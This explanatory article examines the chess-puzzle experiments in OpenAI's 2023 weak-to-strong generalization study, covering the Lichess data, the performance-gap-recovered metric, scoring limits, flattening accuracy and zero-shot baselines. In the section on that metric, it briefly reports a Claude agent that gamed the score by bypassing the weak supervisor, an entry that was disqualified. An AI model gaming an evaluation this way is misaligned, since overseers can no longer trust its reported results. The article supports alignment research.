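# Chess move prediction in OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization study

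## What did OpenAI's study test, and how did it measure success?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on a less capable model's error-prone answers and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named and measured this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using language models of very different sizes. They tested three kinds of task, including chess puzzles, in which small models chose moves and larger models trained on those moves. The larger models usually outperformed the small ones. But for any given small model, the larger the model trained on its moves, the smaller the share of the possible improvement it achieved.

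The study was the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had set up earlier in 2023 to work out how people could control AI far smarter than themselves. Burns and eleven colleagues posted it on 14 December 2023. The same day, OpenAI announced it on its website in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), released open-source code and announced a $10 million grants program for outside researchers. Burns and colleagues presented the paper orally in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna, one of the field's main conferences. In the introduction to the conference version, they slightly softened their 2023 prediction that ordinary human feedback "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, writing only that it "may".

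### The problem and the analogy

When the study appeared, developers steered chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes highly rated behavior more frequent and poorly rated behavior rarer. This depends on raters who can tell good output from bad, and Burns and colleagues worried about what happens once they can't. They give the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its supervisors could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, or even whether it is safe to run.

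In 2023, nobody had a broadly superhuman model on which to test human supervision. Earlier research had mostly either stayed with theory and toy problems or studied people supervising the models of the day, which is easier. The study tested a smaller-scale version of the problem, with a small language model in place of the human and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. The experimenters had the correct answers, so they could check the results.

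Training pushes the large model to reproduce the small model's answers, including the mistakes, and if it did that perfectly it would get exactly the small model's score. It might do better because a large model may already have most of the relevant ability before this training starts. The small model's answers would then only have to make clear which task it should do, and answers with many errors might be good enough for that.

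The setup is also practical. It works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key, and the experiments are quick to repeat because they involve no human raters. But it is an imperfect stand-in for the real problem, and the researchers discuss two differences that may make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could easily copy a human supervisor's errors, whereas the large models in the study had no special practice at predicting the errors of small language models. Second, the training data already contained examples of people performing many of the tested tasks, or similar ones, at full human strength. A future model may never have seen examples of superhuman work, and such abilities could be harder to bring out.

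### The models

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In finetuning, it then trains on a much smaller set of examples of one task, each paired with a label, which is the answer the model should give. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

All the language models in the study started as base models from the GPT-4 family, which consists of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and smaller models with the same general architecture and pretraining data. The models differ in pretraining compute, the total amount of calculation used in the first stage of training. The largest took about ten million times as much as the smallest. Burns and colleagues plot each model by its compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a model at 10⁻² took a hundredth as much as GPT-4. The models that serve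 as supervisors range from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.1. The distance on this scale between a supervisor and the model that learns from it is called the supervisor-student gap.

No one knows how large a gap would matter in practice. Burns and colleagues sketch how such methods might help align a real superhuman system, and they suppose, as an example, that people would have to bridge a gap of at most four orders of magnitude. The widest gaps in the experiments are much larger.

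The "GPT-2-level" supervisor often mentioned in the study is a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The study's series of models did not include GPT-2 itself, GPT-3, or GPT-3.5.

### Three training runs

For each task, and for each pairing of a small model with a large one, the experiment takes three rounds of finetuning:

1. The small model trains on correct answers, which makes it the weak supervisor. The researchers then give it a fresh set of questions and keep its answers, right or wrong, as weak labels.
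2. The large model trains on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Another copy of the same large model trains on correct answers. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

In the first run, the supervisor labeled questions it had not been trained on, because it could have memorized the answers to its training questions, and its labels would then have overstated its ability. For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept closely related questions in the same half. They then tested all three models on the same questions and scored them against the correct answers.

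In the simplest version of the second run, called naive finetuning, the student trains on the weak labels as if they were correct, using the ordinary training objective. The researchers also tried several ways to improve on this, including bootstrapping, in which each model in a chain of increasing size produces labels to train the next.

The ceiling represents what the large model can do when its training data has no errors. Burns and colleagues say it intuitively corresponds to "everything the strong model knows". It differs from model to model and can be far below a perfect score. In the situation the study is meant to imitate, nobody has the correct answers, so nobody could train a ceiling model or measure how far the student fell short of it. The researchers checked students against correct answers many times while developing their methods, which carries some risk of tuning the methods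 to the test. To guard against this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of the development work.

### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks and model sizes, the authors report how much of the distance from supervisor to ceiling the student covered. They call this the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

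Each term is a test score, here the percentage of correct answers. Suppose a weak supervisor solves 40% of a set of puzzles, the strong student trained on its answers solves 52%, and the ceiling model solves 70%. The student gained 12 points out of a possible 30, so its PGR is 12/30, or 0.4 (the study usually gives this as a percentage, 40%). If the student had solved 40%, its PGR would be 0, and if it had solved 70%, its PGR would be 1. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, so a student that solved only 37% would have a PGR of −0.1.

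PGR is a ratio, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. This happened in a side experiment on image recognition, in which Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for two stronger vision models. Both students had pretrained on images without labels, and the effect survived even though their pretraining contained no examples of the task. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test images. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 0.58. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 0.42. PGR can also fall as a student grows, even if the student gets more answers right, because its ceiling rises. On chess, PGR does fall with student size, so the accuracies need to be considered as well.

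PGR is also more sensitive to measurement error when the supervisor's and ceiling's scores are close together. If they are only four points apart, a one-point error in the student's score changes its PGR by 0.25.

The formula also has no term for what the student could already do before finetuning, so a high PGR means that the student ended up near its ceiling, but not necessarily that the weak labels got it there. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a later project in which copies of the company's AI model Claude searched for better weak-to-strong training methods, with PGR as the score to maximize. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, and nine Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. On a set of math problems, however, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and instructed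 the strong model to choose that answer every time, without using the weak supervisor. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry.

### The three settings, and why chess is of interest

For the language setting, the researchers turned 22 public natural language processing (NLP) datasets, on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into questions with two possible answers. In the chess setting, the model received a position from a puzzle on the website Lichess and had to give the best move. The third setting was reward modeling, the part of RLHF in which a model learns to predict human ratings. The model was given two possible replies in a conversation and had to predict which one a human rater preferred, on data that OpenAI had used in training ChatGPT. Students recovered the least of the gap in this setting.

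Chess was the only one of the three settings in which the model had to produce an answer rather than pick between two options. This difference affects how useful a weak label is. With two options and evenly balanced classes, random guessing is right half the time, and anyone who learns that a label is wrong knows the correct answer. A chess position often has a few dozen legal moves, so a random guess is rarely right, and learning that the supervisor's move is wrong still leaves all the others to choose from.

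Because the model has to produce a move instead of choosing between two labels, chess is also a little closer to the worry that prompted the study, which involves models producing work such as a million lines of code. But a single move is a very short piece of output, and Burns and colleagues list "complicated generative tasks" as future work. The two-choice tasks are relevant too, because one use they had in mind for the method was training safety classifiers, which sort acceptable behavior from unacceptable. Later work has often kept to the two-choice format. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the Claude experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used three sets of test problems, on chat replies, mathematics and code, and in each of them the strong model only had to choose between two labels.

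## How was the chess task built and scored?

### The puzzles and their ratings

The puzzles come from games played on Lichess, a free, open-source chess website. Each starts just after a player has made a mistake, and the solver has to find the move that exploits it. Burns and colleagues took their puzzles from a dataset that Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, which tested whether neural networks trained on easy problems could solve harder ones by running for longer. The 2021 study used 600,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings below 1,385 for training and 100,000 with higher ratings for testing. Burns and colleagues instead drew their puzzles at random, so their training and test sets have the same mix of easy and hard ones.

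Exact scoring only makes sense if each puzzle has one right answer. Lichess finds its puzzles with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. In *New Puzzles are here!*, which announced the current collection, Lichess promised that each puzzle would have a "single, crystal-clear solution". *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes how Lichess tests for this. If the best line of play forces checkmate within 15 moves, no other line may do so. If there is no forced mate, the best move's estimated chance of winning must exceed the second-best move's by a wide margin, which Lichess sets at 0.7 on its scale of winning chances.

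The difficulty ratings work like chess players' Elo ratings, which rise after a win, fall after a loss, and change more when the result is unexpected. Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a rated game between the user and the puzzle. If the user solves it, the user's rating rises and the puzzle's falls. Lichess actually uses a related system, Glicko-2, but the research papers use the name Elo. In a companion paper, *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues write that a puzzle's rating settles after hundreds or thousands of users have tried it. Puzzle Elo therefore measures difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for language models.

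### From a puzzle to a line of text

Burns and colleagues gave the model all the moves of the game up to the puzzle position, as text, and the model had to write the next move. They chose this format, rather than the grid of numbers that Schwarzschild and colleagues had used for each position, because GPT-4's pretraining data contained chess games written in the same way.

Chess notation names each square by its column, lettered a to h from White's left, and its row, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. A move consists of a letter for the piece (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight, nothing for a pawn) and the square it goes to. An x marks a capture, + a check and # checkmate, and O-O stands for castling. OpenAI's prompts repeat the move number before Black's move, so a game might begin "1. d4 1... Nf6". The prompt ends with the number of the move the model must supply,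 which also shows whose turn it is.

Lichess explains that each row of its puzzle file gives the position one move before the puzzle begins, so the first move listed is the opponent's and the solution starts with the second. This confused at least one programmer, who asked in the forum thread *Am I missing something in the puzzles database* why the file listed a terrible blunder as the answer. In OpenAI's format, the prompt ends with the opponent's move and the target is the move after it. Many solutions continue for several more moves, which the experiment ignores. The row doesn't include the earlier moves of the game, so anyone rebuilding the dataset has to get them from the game it links to.

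The model has to work out where every piece stands from the list of moves alone, which in a long game means following 80 moves or more. Later researchers have often made this easier. For instance, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, gave their models a list of the pieces and their squares. But a full move list, unlike a bare diagram, shows whether either side has lost the right to castle and whether a pawn can capture en passant. Schwarzschild and colleagues left this information out of their grids.

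### An easy puzzle and a hard one

Burns and colleagues print two examples. The easy one has a rating of 695. After White's 22nd move, a rook to c1, the board looks like this, with White's pieces in capitals and Black's in small letters:

```
8  . . . . r . k .
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . p q . . . . .
5  . . . . . b . .
4  . . . Q . . . .
3  P . . . B . . .
2  . P . . . P P P
1  . . R . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
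```

The two sides have equal material, and White's rook is attacking Black's queen. The prompt ends with "22..." and the target is "Qxc1+", which means the queen takes the rook and gives check. White's bishop can take the queen, winning a queen for a rook, but that move opens the column between Black's rook and White's first row. Black's rook then moves to e1 and gives checkmate, because White's own pawns on f2, g2 and h2 shut the king in. This is called a back-rank mate. White's only other legal reply to the check is to block with the queen on d1, and Black's queen then takes it, also with checkmate.

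The hard example has a rating of 2253, and its prompt covers 41 moves by each side. The target is "Qf5", a move by White's queen from h3 that neither captures anything nor gives check. It attacks a bishop on e5 and a pawn on f7, both undefended. White could instead have captured the f7 pawn with a rook, or captured either of two other pawns.

In the easy puzzle, a player who looks only for captures and checks will quickly find the answer. A model could write "Qxc1+" for equally shallow reasons, without having worked out the mate, and it would get full credit. Such habits don't help with the hard puzzle, where finding the right move requires comparing what happens after each alternative.

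### Training and weak labels

The recipe in the study's appendix is short:

- **Supervisors:** 50,000 random puzzles, with the moves listed by Lichess as labels.
- **Students:** another 50,000 puzzles, with the supervisor's moves as labels.
- **Test set:** 5,000 further puzzles.
- **Training:** five epochs (complete passes through the data) in batches of 32 puzzles, with no early stopping.

Each run updated the model's weights about 7,800 times. The researchers used a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each bootstrapping step.

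Each chess student trained for five epochs on its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, with no early stopping. On the language tasks, models trained for only two epochs, and the researchers stopped a run early based on how well the student matched weak labels held out from training.

The weak labels also differed. On the language tasks, the supervisor provided a soft label, its probability for each of the two answers. On chess, it provided a hard label, a single move, which the researchers obtained by running the supervisor at temperature 0. Temperature controls the randomness in a language model's choice of words, and at 0 the model always writes the continuation it rates most likely. The label is therefore the same whether the supervisor gave the move nearly all of the probability or only slightly more than another move. It doesn't show the student how confident the supervisor was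 or what its second choice was, even when that second choice was the right move.

The test also used temperature 0. The score is the percentage of the 5,000 puzzles on which the model's move matched the listed one. The 95% margin of sampling error is at most about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, and is widest when accuracy is near 50%.

### What the scoring misses

Guessing scores poorly under this system. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested image-generating models on 10,000 Lichess positions and found that a random legal move was correct only 5.5% of the time. OpenAI's models didn't have a list of legal moves and could write an illegal one.

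The scoring also gives no credit for near misses. In the easy example, Black could move the queen to safety on e6, which misses the mate but keeps material level. Black could also take the pawn on g2 with the queen and lose the queen to the king. Both moves score zero, as would an illegal one. A student could learn to avoid gross blunders and choose sound second-best moves without any change in its accuracy, so puzzle accuracy is a fairly coarse measure of what a student has learned about chess.

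The scoring is lenient in that it counts only the first move. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) scored small chess models by position and by whole puzzle, on puzzles with a forced mate in one, two or three moves. The best model found a correct move in 84.6% of the positions but got every move right in only 74.5% of the puzzles.

Scoring is most awkward when the model finds a different move that is just as good. Lichess requires a solution to be the only good move, except for mate in one, where several moves may give checkmate and the website accepts any of them. However, the file lists only one, as another programmer complained in the same forum thread. A model that gives checkmate with a different piece has solved the puzzle by any normal standard, but a comparison with the listed move marks it wrong. Tang avoided this by having Stockfish check the answers and also accepting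 any move that didn't delay the forced mate.

OpenAI scored only the first move of each puzzle. According to Lichess, any first move other than the listed one would leave the player considerably worse off, except in puzzles where the first move can give checkmate.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found more good alternatives than that rule would suggest, but in a highly selected set of moves. To filter weak labels, they used a small network to estimate whether each of the supervisor's moves was right, based on the supervisor's internal activity as it chose the move. They kept the 50,000 puzzles with the highest estimates. The supervisor's move matched the one listed by Lichess on 95.27% of these puzzles. The other 4.73%, roughly 2,400 moves, were wrong according to the dataset, and the researchers used Stockfish to compare each of them with the listed move. Stockfish rated the supervisor's move higher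 in a substantial share of cases.

They also report that "66.1% of NTF-retained moves lead to a winning mate", where NTF is their name for the filter. The figure almost certainly means 66.1% of the 4.73% of moves that were marked wrong, which is some 1,600 moves, or about 3% of those that passed the filter. The quoted sentence alone could refer to all 50,000 moves, but it ends a discussion of the moves marked wrong and appears beside a chart that covers only those.

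The finding that two thirds of the weak supervisor's errors were good moves applies only to the errors that passed the filter. This supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, and the filter had removed nearly all of its errors, leaving those that looked most like correct answers. Selecting trustworthy moves from a large pool naturally favors puzzles that have a second solution. OpenAI didn't filter its weak labels, so good alternatives must have made up a much smaller share of the errors in them.

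A move that leads to mate isn't always as good as the listed one, since the mate may take longer. Multiple mates in one can explain why some of the supervisor's moves were equal to the listed move, but not why Stockfish preferred others to it. Lichess had also used Stockfish, so part of the disagreement may come from a different version or search time. The supervisor's moves that Stockfish rated equal or better do seem to have been useful, since students of all four sizes did slightly worse when Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced them with the listed moves.

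Good moves marked wrong probably have little practical effect on OpenAI's experiment. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all scored on the same test set with the same answers, so these errors would lower all three scores and should change the performance gap recovered (PGR) only a little.

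## How much of the gap did students close when trained on weak moves?

Burns and colleagues found that students trained directly on the smallest supervisors' moves recovered almost none of the gap (a PGR close to zero). PGR rose substantially as supervisors got larger, and it could exceed 40% when the supervisor-student gap was small. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew.

The share of the gap that students closed fell as they got larger, which matters most for the problem the study imitates, where people supervise models more capable than themselves. People will stay about as capable as they are now while models improve, so the closest parallel is a series of increasingly large students trained by the same supervisor.

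The researchers plotted accuracy against student size, with a separate line for each supervisor. The lines for the smallest supervisors look flat. When trained on these supervisors' moves, GPT-4 solved about as many puzzles as a far smaller student, and neither did much better than the supervisor. A student with a PGR close to zero can still improve somewhat on its supervisor if the gap is wide. In a hypothetical case where the supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles and the ceiling model solves 80%, a student with a PGR of 4% solves about 13%.

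The supervisor's skill seems to matter as well as the size of the gap. Burns and colleagues describe PGR as close to zero for the smallest supervisors, and they make no exception for students only slightly larger. A supervisor that is rarely right may give a student too little to learn from, even if the two are close in size. But if very small models all solve few puzzles, their scores also differ little, which makes PGR hard to measure.

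In the text, the researchers call the chess results "more mixed" than those on the language tasks, but in the caption to these plots they describe both as "promising". The caption also mentions "negative PGR scaling" on chess, which means that PGR falls as the student grows, not that PGR is below zero. A PGR below zero would mean that a student did worse than its supervisor. This hardly ever happened across the three settings, but the researchers don't list the exceptions, so some of them may be chess students.

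### No single chess score

The paper has no table of chess results. Its text gives only "close to zero" and "above 40%", and the points on the plots have no printed values, so a figure for any particular pair of models is an estimate read from the plot.

A bar chart near the start of the paper compares the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on chess for only one pair, a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4, the largest student. Since PGR fell as students got larger, this pair should have about the lowest PGR of any pair with that supervisor.

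Summaries of the study sometimes reduce the chess results to one number. The website Brain Drip, for instance, lists a typical chess PGR of "~0.5". Burns and colleagues give no such figure, and it is unclear what it refers to. Even an average over all the pairs would depend on which pairs the researchers chose to train, because adding more pairs with wide gaps would lower it.

### How PGR can fall when accuracy doesn't

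PGR can fall because larger students solve fewer puzzles or because their ceiling is much higher. In the AlexNet experiment, the more accurate student had the lower PGR for the second reason, and the same could be true on chess.

Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, a student trained on its moves solves 32%, and the ceiling model of the same size as the student solves 50%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 40%. If a larger student also solves 32% but its ceiling is 80%, it has gained 12 of a possible 60 points. Its PGR is 20%, half that of the smaller student, even though the two are equally accurate.

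The table adds other scores the larger student might have had. All the numbers are invented, and the supervisor solves 20% in every row.

| Student | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller student | 32% | 50% | 40% |
| Larger student, keeps pace with its ceiling | 44% | 80% | 40% |
| Larger student, improves more slowly | 38% | 80% | 30% |
| Larger student, doesn't improve | 32% | 80% | 20% |
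| Larger student, gets worse | 26% | 80% | 10% |

A student's accuracy equals the supervisor's accuracy plus PGR times the distance from supervisor to ceiling. Accuracy therefore falls only when PGR shrinks by a larger factor than the distance grows. In the table, the distance doubles from 30 points to 60, so the larger student does worse than the smaller one only if its PGR is less than half as high.

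A falling PGR is still a problem if the aim is to get a model to use all of its ability. Both students solve 32% of the puzzles, but the larger one is 48 points below its ceiling and the smaller one only 18.

Similarly, PGR could rise with supervisor size partly because a better supervisor starts closer to the student's ceiling, so the same gain closes a larger share of the gap. A student that improves on its supervisor by 2 points has a PGR of about 3% if the ceiling is 60 points above the supervisor, and 40% if the ceiling is only 5 points above. A high PGR between two models of similar size might therefore represent a gain of only a few points.

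### Did larger students get worse?

In the 2023 version of the paper, Burns and colleagues write that the accuracy curves on chess "appear concave, potentially exhibiting inverse scaling" in student size. Concave here means that each tenfold increase in the student's compute adds less accuracy than the one before. Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse than smaller ones. A concave curve shows inverse scaling only where it declines, and it may instead level off or keep rising more and more slowly.

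If accuracy levels off as students get larger, a developer who trains a larger model on the same weak labels wastes some compute but gets a model no worse than before. If accuracy declines, each supervisor has a best student size, and students larger than that are less accurate. Since human supervisors' ability is more or less fixed, better pretraining would then eventually make the results of naive finetuning worse in absolute terms.

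The conference version, which Burns and colleagues published in 2024, omits the sentence about inverse scaling from the main text but keeps the plots. They don't explain the change. They may have doubted the claim, or they may simply have needed the space, since they also shortened the surrounding discussion and moved a lot of other material to the appendix. In the passage on bootstrapping in both versions, they write more cautiously that accuracy curves under naive finetuning "flatten" as the gap between the models grows.

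The evidence for flattening is better than the evidence for a decline. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes flattening as a general feature of the curves, but describes inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as student size increases, only as a possibility. A small drop from one student size to the next is hard to distinguish from noise. The accuracy axis runs from 0 to 100%, so a two-point drop takes up a fiftieth of the plot's height, and sampling error could produce a difference nearly that large. Two equally good models that each solve about 30% of puzzles in general could easily differ by up to 1.8 points on 5,000 test puzzles, assuming their errors are unrelated. The margin is probably a bit smaller when both models face the same puzzles. A ten-point drop would be far too large for sampling error, but it could still come from one training run that went badly.

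Some students solved fewer puzzles after finetuning on weak labels than the same models had solved before any finetuning. This is clearer evidence that weak labels can do harm than inverse scaling, which compares large students with smaller ones.

### Repeated runs and puzzle difficulty

Burns and colleagues don't mention repeating any of the chess runs or describe any error bars on the chess curves, so each point probably represents a single training run. Two runs with the same model and data can give different results, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. The main plots for the language tasks even out some of this variation by showing the median over 22 datasets, but chess has only one dataset.

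Burns and colleagues' notes on their released code suggest that this variation can matter. They write that the code gives results qualitatively similar to the paper's when the size gap is large and the training is repeated with different random seeds. That advice concerns two-choice tasks. The code also covers image recognition but not chess, so it doesn't help outsiders check the chess curves.

Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the fall in PGR, because the researchers report it as a general pattern across supervisors. These results aren't fully independent, since all students of a given size share one ceiling model. If GPT-4's ceiling run went unusually well, every GPT-4 student would have a lower PGR. But the effect would be small. In the example above, raising the larger student's ceiling from 80% to 83% lowers its PGR only from 20% to 19%. Chance could more easily explain the apparent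 inverse scaling, which may depend on the scores of a few of the largest students.

The paper also lacks results by puzzle difficulty for students trained on weak moves. In OpenAI's announcement of the study, Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 generalized correctly "even to hard problems where the small model failed". They are describing the language results, but chess would be a good place to test the same idea because every puzzle has a difficulty rating. Suppose again that a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its student solves 32%. The extra puzzles might be easy ones that the supervisor happened to get wrong, or hard ones that it wasn't able to solve. Hard ones would be much better evidence that the student was using abilities its supervisor lacked.

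In an appendix, the researchers broke down chess accuracy by puzzle rating, from about 500 to 2,500, for nine model sizes, but only for models with no finetuning and models finetuned on correct answers. A similar breakdown for students trained on weak moves could help explain the flattening. As students grow, they might stop improving at every level of difficulty, or they might keep getting better at hard puzzles while picking up more of the supervisor's mistakes on easy ones. Overall accuracy could look equally flat in both cases.

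## Did students trained on weak moves beat the same models without training?

Training on weak moves did not always help. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after this training than the same base models had solved without finetuning. Performance gap recovered (PGR) can't show this because it doesn't account for the model's performance before finetuning.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues add a zero-shot baseline to the chess plots, which is the accuracy of each base model with no finetuning and no worked examples. This baseline rose with model size. They report that students fell below it "in some cases", when the supervisor was much weaker, but they don't say how many cases there were or how far accuracy dropped.

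### How a student can beat its supervisor and still get worse

Take again two invented students that share a supervisor and both solve 32% of the puzzles. The table adds a zero-shot score for each.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 20% | 20% |
| Zero-shot | 22% | 40% |
| After training on weak moves | 32% | 32% |
| Ceiling | 50% | 80% |
| PGR | 40% | 20% |
| Change from zero-shot | +10 points | −8 points |

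Both students have a positive PGR, but the larger one could already solve 40%, so training on weak moves cost it 8 points.

A student improves on its own starting point only if its PGR is higher than this:

(zero-shot − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For the smaller student, the threshold is 2/30, or about 7%, and its PGR of 40% is well above that. For the larger student, the threshold is 20/60, or about 33%, and its PGR of 20% is too low. In the real experiment, zero-shot accuracy rose with model size while PGR fell, so a large student can be below the threshold even if a small one isn't.

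Training on weak moves may also have made students worse under the smallest supervisors, where PGRs were near zero. Those students ended up little better than their supervisors, so if a student's base model could already solve far more puzzles than its tiny finetuned supervisor, training must have made it worse.

A model that scores lower after finetuning may still be able to find better moves, since finetuning rewarded it for writing the moves that a much smaller model would choose. The drop still matters in practice, because a developer without an answer key could see that finetuning had changed the model's moves, but not whether the new moves were better. With a very weak supervisor, it would sometimes have been best to skip finetuning.

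### Where the untrained models learned chess

Burns and colleagues note that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. The puzzle prompts copy the format of those games, so a base model can attempt a puzzle by continuing the list of moves.

The games record the moves that people played, which weren't always the best ones. Pretraining therefore taught the models to predict what a fairly strong player would probably do next, while the puzzles test whether they can find the best move. The two are usually the same in easy puzzles, because most such players would spot a simple checkmate, but they often differ in hard ones. Finetuning on correct answers should push the model from the likely move toward the best one.

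This may also explain how weak labels can do harm. The large models were pretrained on the moves of players rated 1800 or more. A very small language model probably chooses worse moves than those players, even after finetuning on 50,000 puzzles. A student trained on the small model's labels is then learning from a weaker player than the ones it learned from in pretraining.

The 1800 cutoff is a rating that players earn in games against each other, not a puzzle rating, so it doesn't imply that a base model should be able to solve puzzles rated up to 1800.

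In 2024, commentators used this appendix to explain why some OpenAI models played chess well when most other language models played it badly. The best-known case was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. Carlini (2023) pointed out in *Playing chess with large language models* that until then, only machine learning models designed for games had been good at chess. According to a note added to the forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the model plays at around 1800 to 2000 Elo when prompted correctly.

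Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quoted the passage about 1800-rated players and suggested that it explained why no other company's models had played chess well. The passage describes the data for the GPT-4 family, which doesn't include gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so this explanation is plausible but works only if OpenAI used similar chess data for both.

The same discussion shows how much a model's chess score can depend on the prompt. Willison relays experiments by a blogger known as Dynomight, who got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most effective techniques were including three worked examples and having the model repeat all earlier moves before choosing its own. *Rauno's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, mentions another test in which many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves.

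Those problems mostly affected chat models, which have to play through a conversation. OpenAI's study used base models with prompts that looked like their pretraining data, so the problems probably affected them less. But the prompts for the zero-shot baseline included no worked examples, and a better prompt might have raised the baseline score. If so, more of the students would have scored below the same models without training.

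### Does pretraining leakage undermine the chess results?

Burns and colleagues worry that their results could be too optimistic because the models had already seen people doing the tested tasks during pretraining, a problem they call "pretraining leakage." Superhuman abilities might instead be learned without such demonstrations, for example through reinforcement learning. The researchers also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning.

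Chess is one of the clearest cases of leakage in the study because the researchers know that the pretraining data contained games in the same notation as the test. For language tasks such as simple science questions, they only assume that the data contained similar questions. Lichess puzzles also come from real games, and Burns and colleagues don't say whether they removed those games from the pretraining data. If some remained, a model could have memorized the answer to a puzzle when the player in the original game found the right move.

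The pretraining games include good players' mistakes, and probably few had the best move marked. Even training on easy puzzles alone raised the models' average accuracy above the zero-shot baseline, so finetuning could still improve on what pretraining had taught them.

Leakage also doesn't explain the weak results well. If it inflates students' scores, the near-zero PGRs at wide gaps are more worrying, because students did badly on a task they had seen in pretraining. The better results, such as PGRs above 40% at small gaps, might not carry over to abilities a model has never seen demonstrated. However, leakage may not raise PGR, since it can raise the ceiling as well as the student's score.

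The comparison with zero-shot accuracy depends more heavily on leakage. The pretraining data contained so many good chess moves that large base models already predicted moves well, and training on weak labels could make them worse. If an ability is truly latent, prompting might elicit very little of it, and even a student trained on poor labels could improve on that. Weak labels may therefore be less likely to reduce a model's accuracy on superhuman tasks than they were on chess, but developers would also have no good zero-shot model to fall back on.

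The study's AlexNet experiment avoided leakage, and both students still beat their supervisor, but it involved no chess.

Language models have become much better at chess puzzles since 2023. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, March 2026) found that GPT-5 chose the right first move in 76.7% of puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro in 75.4%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95% on beginner puzzles to 31% on expert ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 88% to 44%. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's zero-shot results because the prompts listed every piece and every legal move, and GPT-5 averaged about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per puzzle. The 2023 models had to write a move straight away.

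New puzzles remove the risk that a model has memorized the answers. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions that the research group generated with a chess engine and that appeared in no other source. When the group published it in December 2025, the best model scored less than 40%. By July 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score of the 55 models tested, at 64%. Epoch AI also tested five human players, most with over-the-board ratings between 1700 and 2400, on samples of 20 puzzles, and they scored between 40% and 75%.

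### Training on correct answers to easy puzzles only

Many of a weak supervisor's labels are wrong, and the correct ones are probably concentrated among the easier puzzles. Burns and colleagues isolated the second problem in a separate chess experiment. They finetuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones, the kind of test for which Schwarzschild and colleagues had built the dataset.

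The researchers tried six maximum ratings for "easy" puzzles, from 800 to 1300 in steps of 100. For each cutoff, they randomly sampled 50,000 puzzles rated at or below it, except at 800, where only 25,000 were available. They also trained models on puzzles of every difficulty. They tested each model on all the test puzzles and, separately, on hard ones rated 2000 or above, and compared each score with the same model's zero-shot score.

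On the full test set, models trained on easy puzzles generally beat their zero-shot baselines. The researchers describe performance as strong even at the 800 cutoff, where the models had half as many training puzzles.

Models finetuned on thousands of correct answers to easy puzzles did about as well on the hard puzzles as the same models without finetuning, or slightly worse.

Burns and colleagues broke accuracy down by puzzle rating and model size for models finetuned only on puzzles rated up to 900 or 1200. Finetuning usually improved accuracy on puzzles somewhat harder than any the models had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. Beyond that the gains faded, and on the hardest puzzles the models did worse than without finetuning.

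The researchers describe this as a shift toward doing well on easy puzzles at the expense of hard ones. They don't identify the mechanism. Easy puzzles may teach a model to favor captures and checks, which would hurt it on puzzles such as the 2253-rated example.

The slight decline on hard puzzles might be partly noise. Only some of the test puzzles are rated 2000 or above, so accuracy on them is less certain than on the full set. If there were 500, for example, the 95% margin of error could be as much as 4.4 percentage points. The lack of improvement is more convincing because the researchers report it across models and cutoffs.

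Puzzle ratings are also an imperfect guide to difficulty for the models, because they measure how hard the whole solution is for people, while the models had to find only the first move. Still, the benefit of easy training faded as ratings rose, which would be odd if ratings were a very poor guide.

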